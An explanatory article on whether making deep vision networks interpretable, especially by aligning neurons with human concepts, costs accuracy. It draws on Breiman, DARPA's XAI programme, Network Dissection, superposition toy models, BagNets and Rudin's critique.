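# The trade-off between interpretability and performance in deep vision models, and whether concept alignment removes it

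## What is being traded, and where the assumption came from

The trade-off between interpretability and performance is the supposed tendency of machine-learning models to become less accurate as they become easier for people to understand. In computer vision, these models are mostly deep neural networks, which sort photographs into categories using millions of numbers that no person chose. Many researchers have assumed that a network people could understand would have to be less accurate, while others call this a myth. Some try to avoid this loss of accuracy by training individual parts of a network to respond to things that people have words for. Others think a network's capability and its readability are largely unrelated.

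This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. "Performance" and "interpretability" each have several meanings in this literature, and evidence about one pair of meanings does not settle the question for another.

### From pixels to a class

A male red-winged blackbird is black with a red patch on its shoulder. A computer stores a photograph of the bird as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for deep vision models, the photograph is 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes in those numbers and returns a score for each class on its list.

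A convolutional network, the type of classifier behind most of the early results, computes the scores in stages called layers. The first layer holds a set of small filters, each a patch of weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the photograph, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large total wherever dark turns to light from left to right, such as along one edge of the reed. The totals, arranged by position, form a new picture called the filter's activation map. The network sets the negative totals to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps. Several layers later, a map may have high values only where the photograph shows something as complicated as a wing.

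In the simplest design, the last step averages each final map down to one number and takes a weighted sum of these numbers for every class. The network picks the class with the highest sum. Suppose there were only two final maps, one strong on red patches and one strong on black plumage, and the blackbird photograph gave them averages of 4 and 2. If the class "red-winged blackbird" had weights of 1.5 and 0.5, its score would be 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. The class "crow", with weights of −1 and 1.5, would score −1 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = −1. Real networks have hundreds of maps in a layer, and training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors on labelled photographs.

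A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's output; in a convolutional network, it is one channel, the output of one filter. A feature is a direction in the layer's activation space (the space with one axis for each neuron) that responds to some pattern. A concept is a visual property that people can name and recognise, such as "red shoulder patch". In the example with two maps, neuron, feature and concept coincide, but they need not. A network could represent the red patch as equal activity in two neurons, so that the feature lies diagonally between their axes. It could also have a feature for a mixture of reed and blurred water that people have no name for.

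Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns, such as red shoulder patches and car tail-lights, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

### What performance and interpretability can mean

Performance usually means test accuracy, the share of correct answers on photographs from the same collection as the training images but not used in training. It can also mean transfer, which is how useful the network's layers are for a task it wasn't trained on. Researchers often measure transfer with a linear probe, which means freezing the network, running new images through it and training only a linear classifier on the resulting features. A third measure, robustness, is accuracy on changed images, such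 as a blackbird shown at dusk, blurred, or cut out and pasted onto a car park. A network that relied on the reeds around the bird could classify every test photograph from a marsh correctly but fail when the bird sat on a fence.

Interpretability in the oldest sense means that people can read the decision rule. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives an example from his work on delays in criminal trials. He grew a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through simple questions about the case, and explained it to the judges of Colorado. One question was whether the case came from District N, where delays were longer, and as Breiman left he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

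Deep networks rarely offer a rule of that kind, and much of the research on them therefore examines whether single neurons have single meanings. In another sense, a model is interpretable if its explanations help people do something. Gunning and Aha use this sense in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The programme, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, judged explanations through experiments that measured users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on a task and whether they trusted the system when they should.

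A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Breiman also grew a decision tree on handwritten digits, using only the brightness of 256 pixels. Anyone can trace the tree's path to an answer, but each step tests the brightness of one pixel, which is not something people would name in a picture. The tree got 17.1% of the test digits wrong. In AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, some neurons respond to recognisable objects, but several more layers then mix their outputs together, so no readable rule leads from the objects to the class.

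Explanations can fail even when they look clear. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show a user where the network's evidence lies in the picture, but not why the answer is a dog.

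### Scoring a neuron with Network Dissection

Judging by eye whether a neuron represents a concept such as "wing" invites wishful thinking, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a numerical measure in *Network Dissection*. Their method treats each neuron as a crude detector and measures how well the area where it is active overlaps with the area that people have marked as a given concept. The marked areas come from Broden, a dataset they built from several existing collections. It has labels for over a thousand concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and most are marked pixel by pixel.

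The procedure first runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation map. It then finds the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole dataset. Next it enlarges each map to the size of the marked-up image and keeps only the positions at or above the threshold. This leaves a mask M(x) for each image x, which the method compares with L(x), the area that people labelled with the concept. The score is the intersection over union:

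IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Both are summed over all images with a label in the concept's category (for a wing, all images with labelled parts). A score of 1 would mean that the neuron's mask matches the concept's exactly.

Suppose the concept is "wing" and the dataset has three images. In the blackbird photograph, the neuron's mask covers 200 pixels and the labelled wing covers 300, with 120 in common, so the union is 200 + 300 − 120 = 380. In a picture of a car, the mask covers 50 pixels and there is no wing. In a picture of a gull, the wing covers 170 pixels and the mask is empty because the neuron stays below its threshold. The intersections add up to 120 and the unions to 380 + 50 + 170 = 600, so the score is 120/600 = 0.20. If the overlap on the blackbird had been only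 20 pixels, the score would have been 20/700, or about 0.03.

Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector if its score is above 0.04, so the first of these neurons would pass and the second would not. This threshold is lenient, since a neuron can pass with 95% of the combined area outside the overlap. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. To summarize a layer, they count the different concepts for which it has a detector.

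Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the labels on AlexNet neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found in that layer. A neuron that tracks something absent from Broden scores badly however clear its meaning. The method can also overrate a neuron, because the score ignores everything below the top 0.5% of activity, and Bau and colleagues keep only the best match when a neuron meets the threshold for several concepts. A polysemantic neuron can therefore be counted as a wing detector. The method measures alignment with a concept, which a neuron can have without being monosemantic.

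In their most important experiment for the trade-off, they took an AlexNet trained on photographs of places and mixed the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer using a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the activation space without stretching it. For example, in the two-neuron case, the blackbird's activations were 4 for red patch and 2 for black plumage. If we rotate these by 45 degrees, they become (4 + 2)/√2 ≈ 4.24 and (2 − 4)/√2 ≈ −1.41, and each new neuron blends both concepts. But if we rotate the class weights in the same way, from 1.5 and 0.5 to about 1.41 and −0.71, the score for "red-winged blackbird" is still 7.

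The same holds for 256 neurons. If the original network is g(f(x)), where f is the layers up to the rotation and g is the rest, then rotating the output of f, undoing the rotation and applying g gives the same output for every image, so accuracy and robustness cannot change. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretable neurons are neither an inevitable result of a network's power to discriminate nor necessary for it.

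This is strong evidence that good accuracy does not require concept-aligned neurons. It does not show how requiring them would affect accuracy, because the rotation comes after training and the network never has to learn under a constraint. Some of their other comparisons come closer to testing this, with mixed results. Adding batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on places from 50.0% to 50.5% and cut the number of detectors substantially. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer, along with simplifying the final stage, produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a point. Both accuracy differences are very small. Across architectures there was no sign of a trade-off. ResNet, by far the deepest network in the comparison, had the most detectors, and the much shallower AlexNet had the fewest.

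Bau and colleagues also tested transfer by training linear classifiers on the frozen networks to recognise human actions in photographs. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better, but the best result came from a ResNet trained on objects, which had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on places. The researchers suggest that performance depends on which concepts a network has as well as how many.

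### Two senses of alignment, and three datasets

Network Dissection inspects an existing network. Concept alignment instead trains or arranges a model so that individual neurons respond to individual human concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to the red shoulder patch and another to the black plumage. The score above is a natural test of whether this has worked.

Similarity alignment has a confusingly similar name but a different aim. It is meant to make a model treat two images as similar when people judge them similar, and it does not concern single neurons. Shown a blackbird, a crow and a red car, most people would pick the car as the odd one out, so a similarity-aligned model should place the two birds closer together than either is to the car.

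A common measure of the similarity of two images is the dot product of their activations, which does not change when both sets of activations are multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation. If the blackbird's activations are 4 and 2 and a crow photograph's are 1 and 3, their dot product is 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10. After the 45-degree rotation, the blackbird's activations are about 4.24 and −1.41 and the crow's are about 2.83 and 1.41, so the dot product is still 4.24 × 2.83 − 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 10. A network could therefore match human similarity judgments perfectly without having any neuron that corresponds to a concept. Applying results about alignment with human similarity judgments to the alignment of neurons with concepts, or the reverse, requires a separate argument.

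Three datasets come up repeatedly in this research. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled for 312 attributes such as wing pattern and bill shape, so it is the usual dataset for testing concept-based models. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes and has long been the main benchmark for accuracy. THINGS contains photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and researchers have collected millions of human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out.

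### How the trade-off became an assumption

Breiman's essay contains an early and unusually blunt statement that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He put "interpretability" in brackets after "simplicity", as if the two were the same thing. He was writing for fellow statisticians, most of whom he thought clung to simple models of their data without checking how well those models predicted.

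He compared single decision trees with random forests on ten datasets. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their votes. The forest made fewer errors on all ten. The gap was slight on some datasets, such as diabetes (24.2% for the forest against 25.3% for the single tree), and large on others, such as letter recognition (3.4% against 12.4%). It was widest in percentage points on handwritten digits (6.2% against 17.1%).

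However, Breiman measured only accuracy. He graded interpretability without measuring it, giving decision trees an A+ and random forests an F. The grades are plausible for readable decision rules, but the comparison is irrelevant to whether a deep network's neurons could have clear meanings without reducing its accuracy.

Later writers who cite the essay for the trade-off also tend to omit that Breiman thought choosing between accuracy and interpretability was the wrong way to frame the problem. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", he wrote, and he argued that an accurate black box could supply more of it. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression (a standard simple model) had an error rate of 17.4% and a forest 12.3%. He scrambled one variable at a time, measured how much the forest's errors rose, and found two variables that mattered most. Using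 either one alone brought the error down to 14.3%. The usual reading of the logistic regression had pointed to two different variables, and with only those two its error rose to 22.9%.

Fifteen years later, the conflict appeared as a premise for public funding. On 10 August 2016, DARPA issued a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. According to the call, the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The call gives no measurement or reference to support this.

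The well-known chart appears in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the slides for a meeting with applicants the next day. It places the names of common techniques, from neural networks to decision trees, on axes of prediction accuracy and explainability. The slide labels the chart "notional", and it was not based on data. Rudin later objected that the axes are not quantified either. The explainability axis could not have had an agreed scale in 2016, since DARPA itself described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research problem. Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019, still calling it notional, as did a later DARPA presentation, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which dates the techniques to "circa 2016".

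DARPA set up the programme to find methods that would be easier to explain while keeping a high level of performance, so it did not regard the trade-off as unavoidable. Gunning told applicants to expect about eight to twelve teams, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. One of the programme's strategies was to modify deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, which is close to what researchers now call concept alignment. Some of the money went to research on how interpretability relates to performance. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later paper on the method described above, acknowledges funding from the programme, and its conclusion links the interpretability of a network's units to how well its features generalise.

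By the end of the decade, a survey could mention the trade-off in passing. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed roughly 400 contributions to the field. In the introduction, they state that there is a trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency, by which they mean how far people can understand the model without further help. They cite one other survey in support and no experiment. They immediately qualify the claim by adding that understanding a system better can help people correct its deficiencies, and towards the end they endorse guidelines that would have developers consider standard interpretable models before opaque ones.

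## The view that interpretability costs accuracy

DARPA's chart and the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues present the trade-off as fact but give no argument for it. Three serious arguments do support it. If people restrict which models they will accept, the best acceptable model may be worse than the best model overall. A list of named concepts may leave out information that a classifier needs, and a network that reserves a neuron for every concept may run out of neurons. Each argument is sound under certain conditions, and the disagreement is mostly about whether deep vision models meet those conditions.

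### Choosing from fewer models

Suppose a researcher may choose any classifier in a collection H, such as all the possible settings of one network's weights. If she insists on a classifier that people can understand, she has to choose from a smaller collection, H_I, whose members all belong to H as well. Write R(h) for the true error of a classifier h, meaning the probability that it misclassifies a new photograph from the same source as the training photographs. Then

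min R(h) over all h in H ≤ min R(h) over all h in H_I

This holds under any definition of interpretability, because the best classifier in H_I was available in H all along.

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning to measure how much accuracy a simpler model loses. It looks for the model with the lowest error at each level of complexity, and the resulting curve shows how much error a simpler model adds. In one example, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight. Its mean squared error is 0.25 with both measurements and 2.04 with neither. The paper's figures imply an error of about 0.42 for the best model that uses height alone, so leaving out weight adds about 0.17. The other examples are decision trees and clustering, where one can measure complexity by counting splits or clusters. There is no agreed count of this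 kind for deep networks.

The inequality also allows the loss of accuracy to be zero. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, considers the set of models whose error is within some small margin of the best. This set can contain many different models, and interpretability requires giving up accuracy only if none of them is interpretable. For example, someone choosing between the original AlexNet and the rotated one described earlier could pick the original for its many concept detectors without losing accuracy.

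There is a deeper problem with the argument. It compares the best classifier in each collection, but a researcher never gets to pick the best one. She has a limited number of training photographs, and her algorithm picks whichever classifier does well on those. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out what follows from this, noting that there had been no formal study of the statistical cost of interpretability. They split the true error of a learned classifier ĥ into two parts:

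R(ĥ) = R\* + (R(ĥ) − R\*)

R\* is the approximation error, the lowest true error of any classifier in the collection. It doesn't depend on the training data. The part in brackets is the estimation error, which is how much worse the learned classifier is than the best one in the collection. It arises because some classifiers do well on the training photographs by luck, and this is more likely in a larger collection.

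A restriction can never reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error. The outcome depends on which change is larger. Suppose the best classifier in H has an error of 8% and the best in H_I has an error of 10%. With invented but plausible estimation errors, all three outcomes can occur:

| Training photographs | Error when learning from H | Error when learning from H_I | Effect of the restriction |
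|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 + 7 = 15% | 10 + 2 = 12% | 3 points lower |
| More | 8 + 3 = 11% | 10 + 1 = 11% | None |
| Very many | 8 + 0.2 = 8.2% | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1% | 1.9 points higher |

How many photographs count as "very many" depends roughly on how flexible the classifiers are. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a collection of two-class classifiers. It is the largest number of examples that the collection can label in every possible way. With m training examples, the gap between training error and true error is, with high probability, at most about √(d/m) for every classifier in the collection, ignoring constants and a small term for the level of confidence. The estimation error is at most twice this bound. When m is far larger than d, the estimation error almost vanishes, but any approximation error that the restriction adds remains as a loss of accuracy. Other things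 being equal, we should therefore expect a loss to show up more readily with ImageNet than with the much smaller CUB.

Even with little data, a restriction does not always help. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a collection contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/m, which is much faster than √(d/m). With 100,000 examples and ignoring constants, a full collection with d = 1,000 that contains a nearly perfect classifier has an estimation error of around 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. A restricted collection with d = 100 that does not contain one has an estimation error of around √(100/100,000) ≈ 0.03, and its approximation error is also larger.

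They also explain that an interpretable classifier as accurate as any other may exist but take too much computation to find. For example, a readable rule for the red-winged blackbird might be "black with a red shoulder patch, or brown with a streaked breast, or mottled with an orange shoulder patch", which would cover adult males, females and young males. Even when a perfect rule with three alternatives exists, no algorithm can reliably find a good one in a reasonable time as the number of attributes grows, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The task becomes manageable if the algorithm may instead return a long list of conditions, each of the form "black or brown or mottled", with one item from each alternative. But with only ten yes-or-no attributes there are 20³ = 8,000 such conditions to consider, and the resulting list could be too long for anyone to follow.

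This analysis shows that the inequality doesn't settle whether interpretability reduces accuracy, but the analysis can't predict the result for any particular vision model. It assumes an algorithm that finds the lowest possible training error, whereas researchers train deep networks by approximate methods. It also requires that the judgment of what counts as interpretable not depend on the training photographs. The theory therefore doesn't cover a researcher who trains a network, looks at what its neurons respond to in those same photographs, and then decides whether to accept it.

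### What a list of concepts leaves out

A more specific argument applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts from the image and then predict the class from that list alone. These models must therefore assign the same class to two photographs that produce the same list, even if they show different species.

Write c for the concepts in a photograph, y for its class and p(y|c) for the share of photographs with concepts c that belong to class y. Whatever answer the model gives for c, it will be right for a share p(y|c) of those photographs, so the best it can do is to name the most common class. Averaging over all photographs gives a ceiling:

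accuracy ≤ E[max over y of p(y|c)]

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four species, and the list has three concepts:

| Species | Black plumage | Red shoulder patch | Yellow head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tricoloured blackbird | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yellow-headed blackbird | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crow | Yes | No | No |

A model that uses only these concepts can identify every crow and every yellow-headed blackbird, which make up half of the photographs. The other half show two equally common species that share the same concepts, so choosing either one is right half of the time. The model's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, however large the network or its training set. A classifier given the whole image does not have this limit, because it can distinguish the two species by the white edge on the tricoloured blackbird's red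 patch.

Adding "white edge on shoulder patch" to the list would raise the ceiling to 100% if every photograph of a tricoloured blackbird showed the edge. If only half did, the other half, 12.5% of the dataset, would still have the same listed concepts as red-winged ones, and the ceiling would be 87.5%. The ceiling also depends on how common the species are. With the original three concepts, if red-winged blackbirds made up 40% of the photographs and tricoloured ones 10%, a model that labelled both species "red-winged" would misclassify only the 10%, and the ceiling would be 90%.

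The argument therefore sets a limit for a given list of concepts, not for concepts in general. A longer list can raise that limit, but it is harder to read and more expensive to label. Because k yes-or-no concepts allow at most 2^k combinations, it takes at least 8 to tell CUB's 200 species apart and at least 10 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These minimums assume that each concept divides the classes evenly, which nameable properties such as "yellow head" rarely do. Some differences between species may have no familiar name at all.

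The ceiling also applies only if the class prediction depends on nothing but the concepts themselves. Leakage violates this condition, because a predicted value of 0.93 rather than 0.87 can carry extra information about the species. The ceiling also does not apply to a network in which some neurons stand for concepts and others remain unlabelled, since the unlabelled neurons form a side channel for other information. Measurements are needed to establish whether real concept bottleneck models lose accuracy, and how much.

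### Sharing neurons

The third argument is that giving each concept its own neuron wastes capacity. A neuron for red shoulder patches would be inactive for most photographs, and superposition would let the network use it for other features as well. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how superposition can arise in networks small enough to analyse completely.

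Their simplest network receives a list of n feature values, x, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of weights, b is an adjustable offset called a bias, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features counting more.

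A network that has to store two features in a single number, h, could keep the first and ignore the second. Or it could use W = [1, −1], which stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8. The network multiplies this by 1 and −1 to get 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns them into 0.8 and 0, which is exact. If only the second feature is present, with a value of 0.6, h is −0.6 and the output is again exact. The scheme fails only when both are present. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, h is 0.2, and the output is 0.2 and 0.

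Which option is better depends on how often the two features appear together. If two equally important features each appear independently in 5% of inputs, sharing gives an average squared error of about 0.0008. Ignoring one feature gives 0.016, even if the bias fills in that feature's average value. If both features are always present, sharing gives 0.33 and ignoring one gives 0.08. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a wide range of feature frequencies and degrees of importance and found an abrupt change from one solution to the other.

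The researchers trained a network to store five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, in two dimensions, and it placed them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A negative bias lowers this interference, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. In another experiment, the five features differed in importance. When all of them were present in every input, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three.

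These networks store features in shared directions, but the argument about concept alignment depends on features sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, one for positive values and one for negative values, so the 40 neurons in one experiment could handle 20 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but when they were rare, the network handled more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. On this account, forcing each neuron to represent one concept would be like making the network smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that a penalty on neuron activity removed superposition from their toy models but increased the error.

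Real vision models show signs of something similar. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, rises with depth, as the theory would predict, since deeper layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But polysemantic neurons can also arise for reasons other than a lack of space. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which they arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Removing polysemantic neurons of this kind need not reduce accuracy.

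*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) contains the best direct evidence against this view, also from toy models. Jermyn and colleagues compressed 512 features, of which eight were present at a time on average, into 64 numbers and trained a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to recover them. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its response to its strongest feature was more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all 512. When they changed only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, the networks ended up with the same loss (the error that training minimises) but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that came close to the threshold.

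Jermyn and colleagues also produced this result deliberately. They noticed that monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept each neuron silent unless its feature was clearly present. They therefore started training with all biases near −1, which silenced every neuron, and let the biases drift upwards until neurons began to respond. This gave mostly monosemantic networks across the learning rates they tried, with about the same loss as before. On a version of the absolute-value task, the networks that were more monosemantic had lower losses.

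However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features. When Jermyn and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layer, the more monosemantic networks performed better than the others above 512 neurons, slightly worse at 256, 384 and 512, and the same from 16 to 128. They suggest, with little confidence, that polysemantic neurons may be how a network compensates for having too few neurons for its task. Adding neurons would solve this but require more computation, and an attempt to reduce the computation by removing connections increased the loss considerably. Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were numbers in the compressed input.

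The capacity argument therefore depends on the ratio of useful features to neurons, which nobody knows for a real vision model. Elhage and colleagues also doubted that neurons are the right thing to count, because the real limit on a network is computation. A design that activated only the neurons it needed for each image could have many more of them for a similar amount of computation. They thought such a design might make superposition unnecessary, but they had not built a competitive one.

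Another option is to leave the neurons unchanged and search for features after training, which doesn't affect the original network's accuracy. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a small language model. Superposition remained a problem, however. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference a central issue for anyone who wants to understand a whole model rather than its response to one example.

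### Small patches on ImageNet

Toy models can show that interpretability could reduce accuracy, but not that it does so for photographs. In an early experiment on ImageNet, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested a strict form of interpretability. Their paper, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNets, networks that score small patches of an image separately and then average the results.

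Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. Layers in such a network combine neighbouring positions, so a neuron near the end can respond to most of the image. They replaced many of the filters that cover three by three positions with filters that cover one, so each final activation depended on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A linear classifier scored every patch for every class, and the prediction was the class with the highest average score.

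Anyone can therefore see exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer. These contributions showed that the networks often recognised a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to be photographed holding it. A weakness of the design is that it ignores the patches' positions, so a picture of five separate wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

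Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Accuracy was 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet's, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Earlier methods that counted local features without deep learning had reached at most 75%. VGG-16, an ordinary deep network they used for comparison, scored 90.1% on unaltered images, apparently by the same measure.

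Restricting BagNets to small image patches fairly clearly reduced their accuracy. The networks had the same training data and nearly the same architecture, and accuracy rose by about seven points when the patches grew from 17 to 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge suggest BagNets for uses where people would accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a clearer explanation. BagNets were also slower, processing about 155 images a second, against 570 for ResNet-50.

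The loss of accuracy was smaller than most people would have guessed, but the interpretability gained was narrow. Brendel and Bethge define interpretability as the way a model combines evidence from patches into a decision. A deep network still computes the 2,048 features behind each patch score, and nothing ties those features to concepts. A user can see that the fingers counted towards "tench" but not which properties of the fingers mattered. The experiment measures the accuracy lost by making a model add up its evidence openly, which is a different constraint from requiring it to have neurons for fins and fingers.

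### Pushing neurons towards single classes

An experiment on single neurons seems more relevant to concept alignment. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made neurons more or less selective for particular classes during training and measured the effect on accuracy. Earlier studies had mostly switched off selective neurons in trained networks, which can show whether a network relies on those neurons but not whether it needed to develop them.

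Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the other classes, μ_rest:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a neuron averages 4 for red-winged blackbirds and 1 for everything else, its index is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the network and added it to the training objective:

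loss = classification loss − α × average SI

Training rewards selectivity when α is positive and penalises it when α is negative. The researchers trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting.

The main test used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Without intervention, the average selectivity index was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57%. Reducing the index to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was not statistically different from accuracy without intervention, and below about 0.10 it fell further and further. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at the strongest, accuracy dropped to around 25%.

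For ResNet20 on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and almost eliminating it lowered accuracy by around two points. VGG16 lost half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of five. Accuracy did not improve in either network, so the gain on Tiny ImageNet may not be general. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks.

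A network could have satisfied the penalty by rotating its activation space, as in the AlexNet experiment. Each neuron would then look unselective, but combinations of neurons would be as selective as before. However, the most selective combination Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective as the penalty increased. A separate comparison that ignores rotations confirmed that the networks had learned different representations, so the penalty had changed more than the choice of axes.

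A neuron can be interpretable without being class-selective, or the reverse, so this is not strong evidence for a trade-off. In a network trained on CUB, a neuron that detects wings perfectly would have an index close to 0, because all 200 species have wings and its average activation would be similar for all of them. A neuron that responds to red shoulder patches, reeds and blurred water is polysemantic, but its index would be close to 1 if these appeared together only in photographs of red-winged blackbirds. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge the related limitation that a neuron with some information about many classes gets a low score.

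The index is a better guide to interpretability in the last layers, where a neuron that responds only to blackbirds is at least easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos report similar results when they applied the intervention only to the final three layers, so the harm does not come solely from damaging the edge detectors at the start of the network. Even in the final layers, rewarding selectivity penalises neurons that several classes share. A neuron for red shoulder patches that serves both the red-winged and the tricoloured blackbird scores lower than one that serves only the first, though it matches the concept better. The experiment is good evidence that reserving neurons for single classes reduces accuracy, but much weaker evidence that accuracy also falls when neurons represent wings or red patches, which many classes can use.

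## The view that the trade-off is a myth

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that the gap in accuracy between the best interpretable model and the best model overall is often close to zero, and that researchers would discover this more often if they tried to build interpretable models instead of assuming that such models must be worse. She doesn't dispute that the best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall.

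Two years later, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) put it more strongly in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". They say this holds when one considers the whole process of turning data into knowledge, from collecting and cleaning the data to acting on the results, and not just one round of training.

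### Old trees, new networks and repaired data

Part of the argument is that the comparisons are unfair. DARPA's chart ranks techniques from different decades as if they had all been run on the same data. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a 1984 decision-tree algorithm, with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She also thinks the belief in a trade-off sustains itself, because researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, many never try to build an interpretable model, and the software for building one is poor.

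Rudin adds that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls. This objection could be made against BagNets, the networks that score small patches separately, because nobody has to choose that restriction. But Rudin defines an interpretable model as one with a constrained form, so any test of how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable has to compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one. The accuracy BagNets lose is a real effect of their constraint, even if other constraints reduce accuracy less.

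Rudin also argues, more originally, that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and fix mistakes in the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy data, including free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, and the most accurate models they found were small and used meaningful features.

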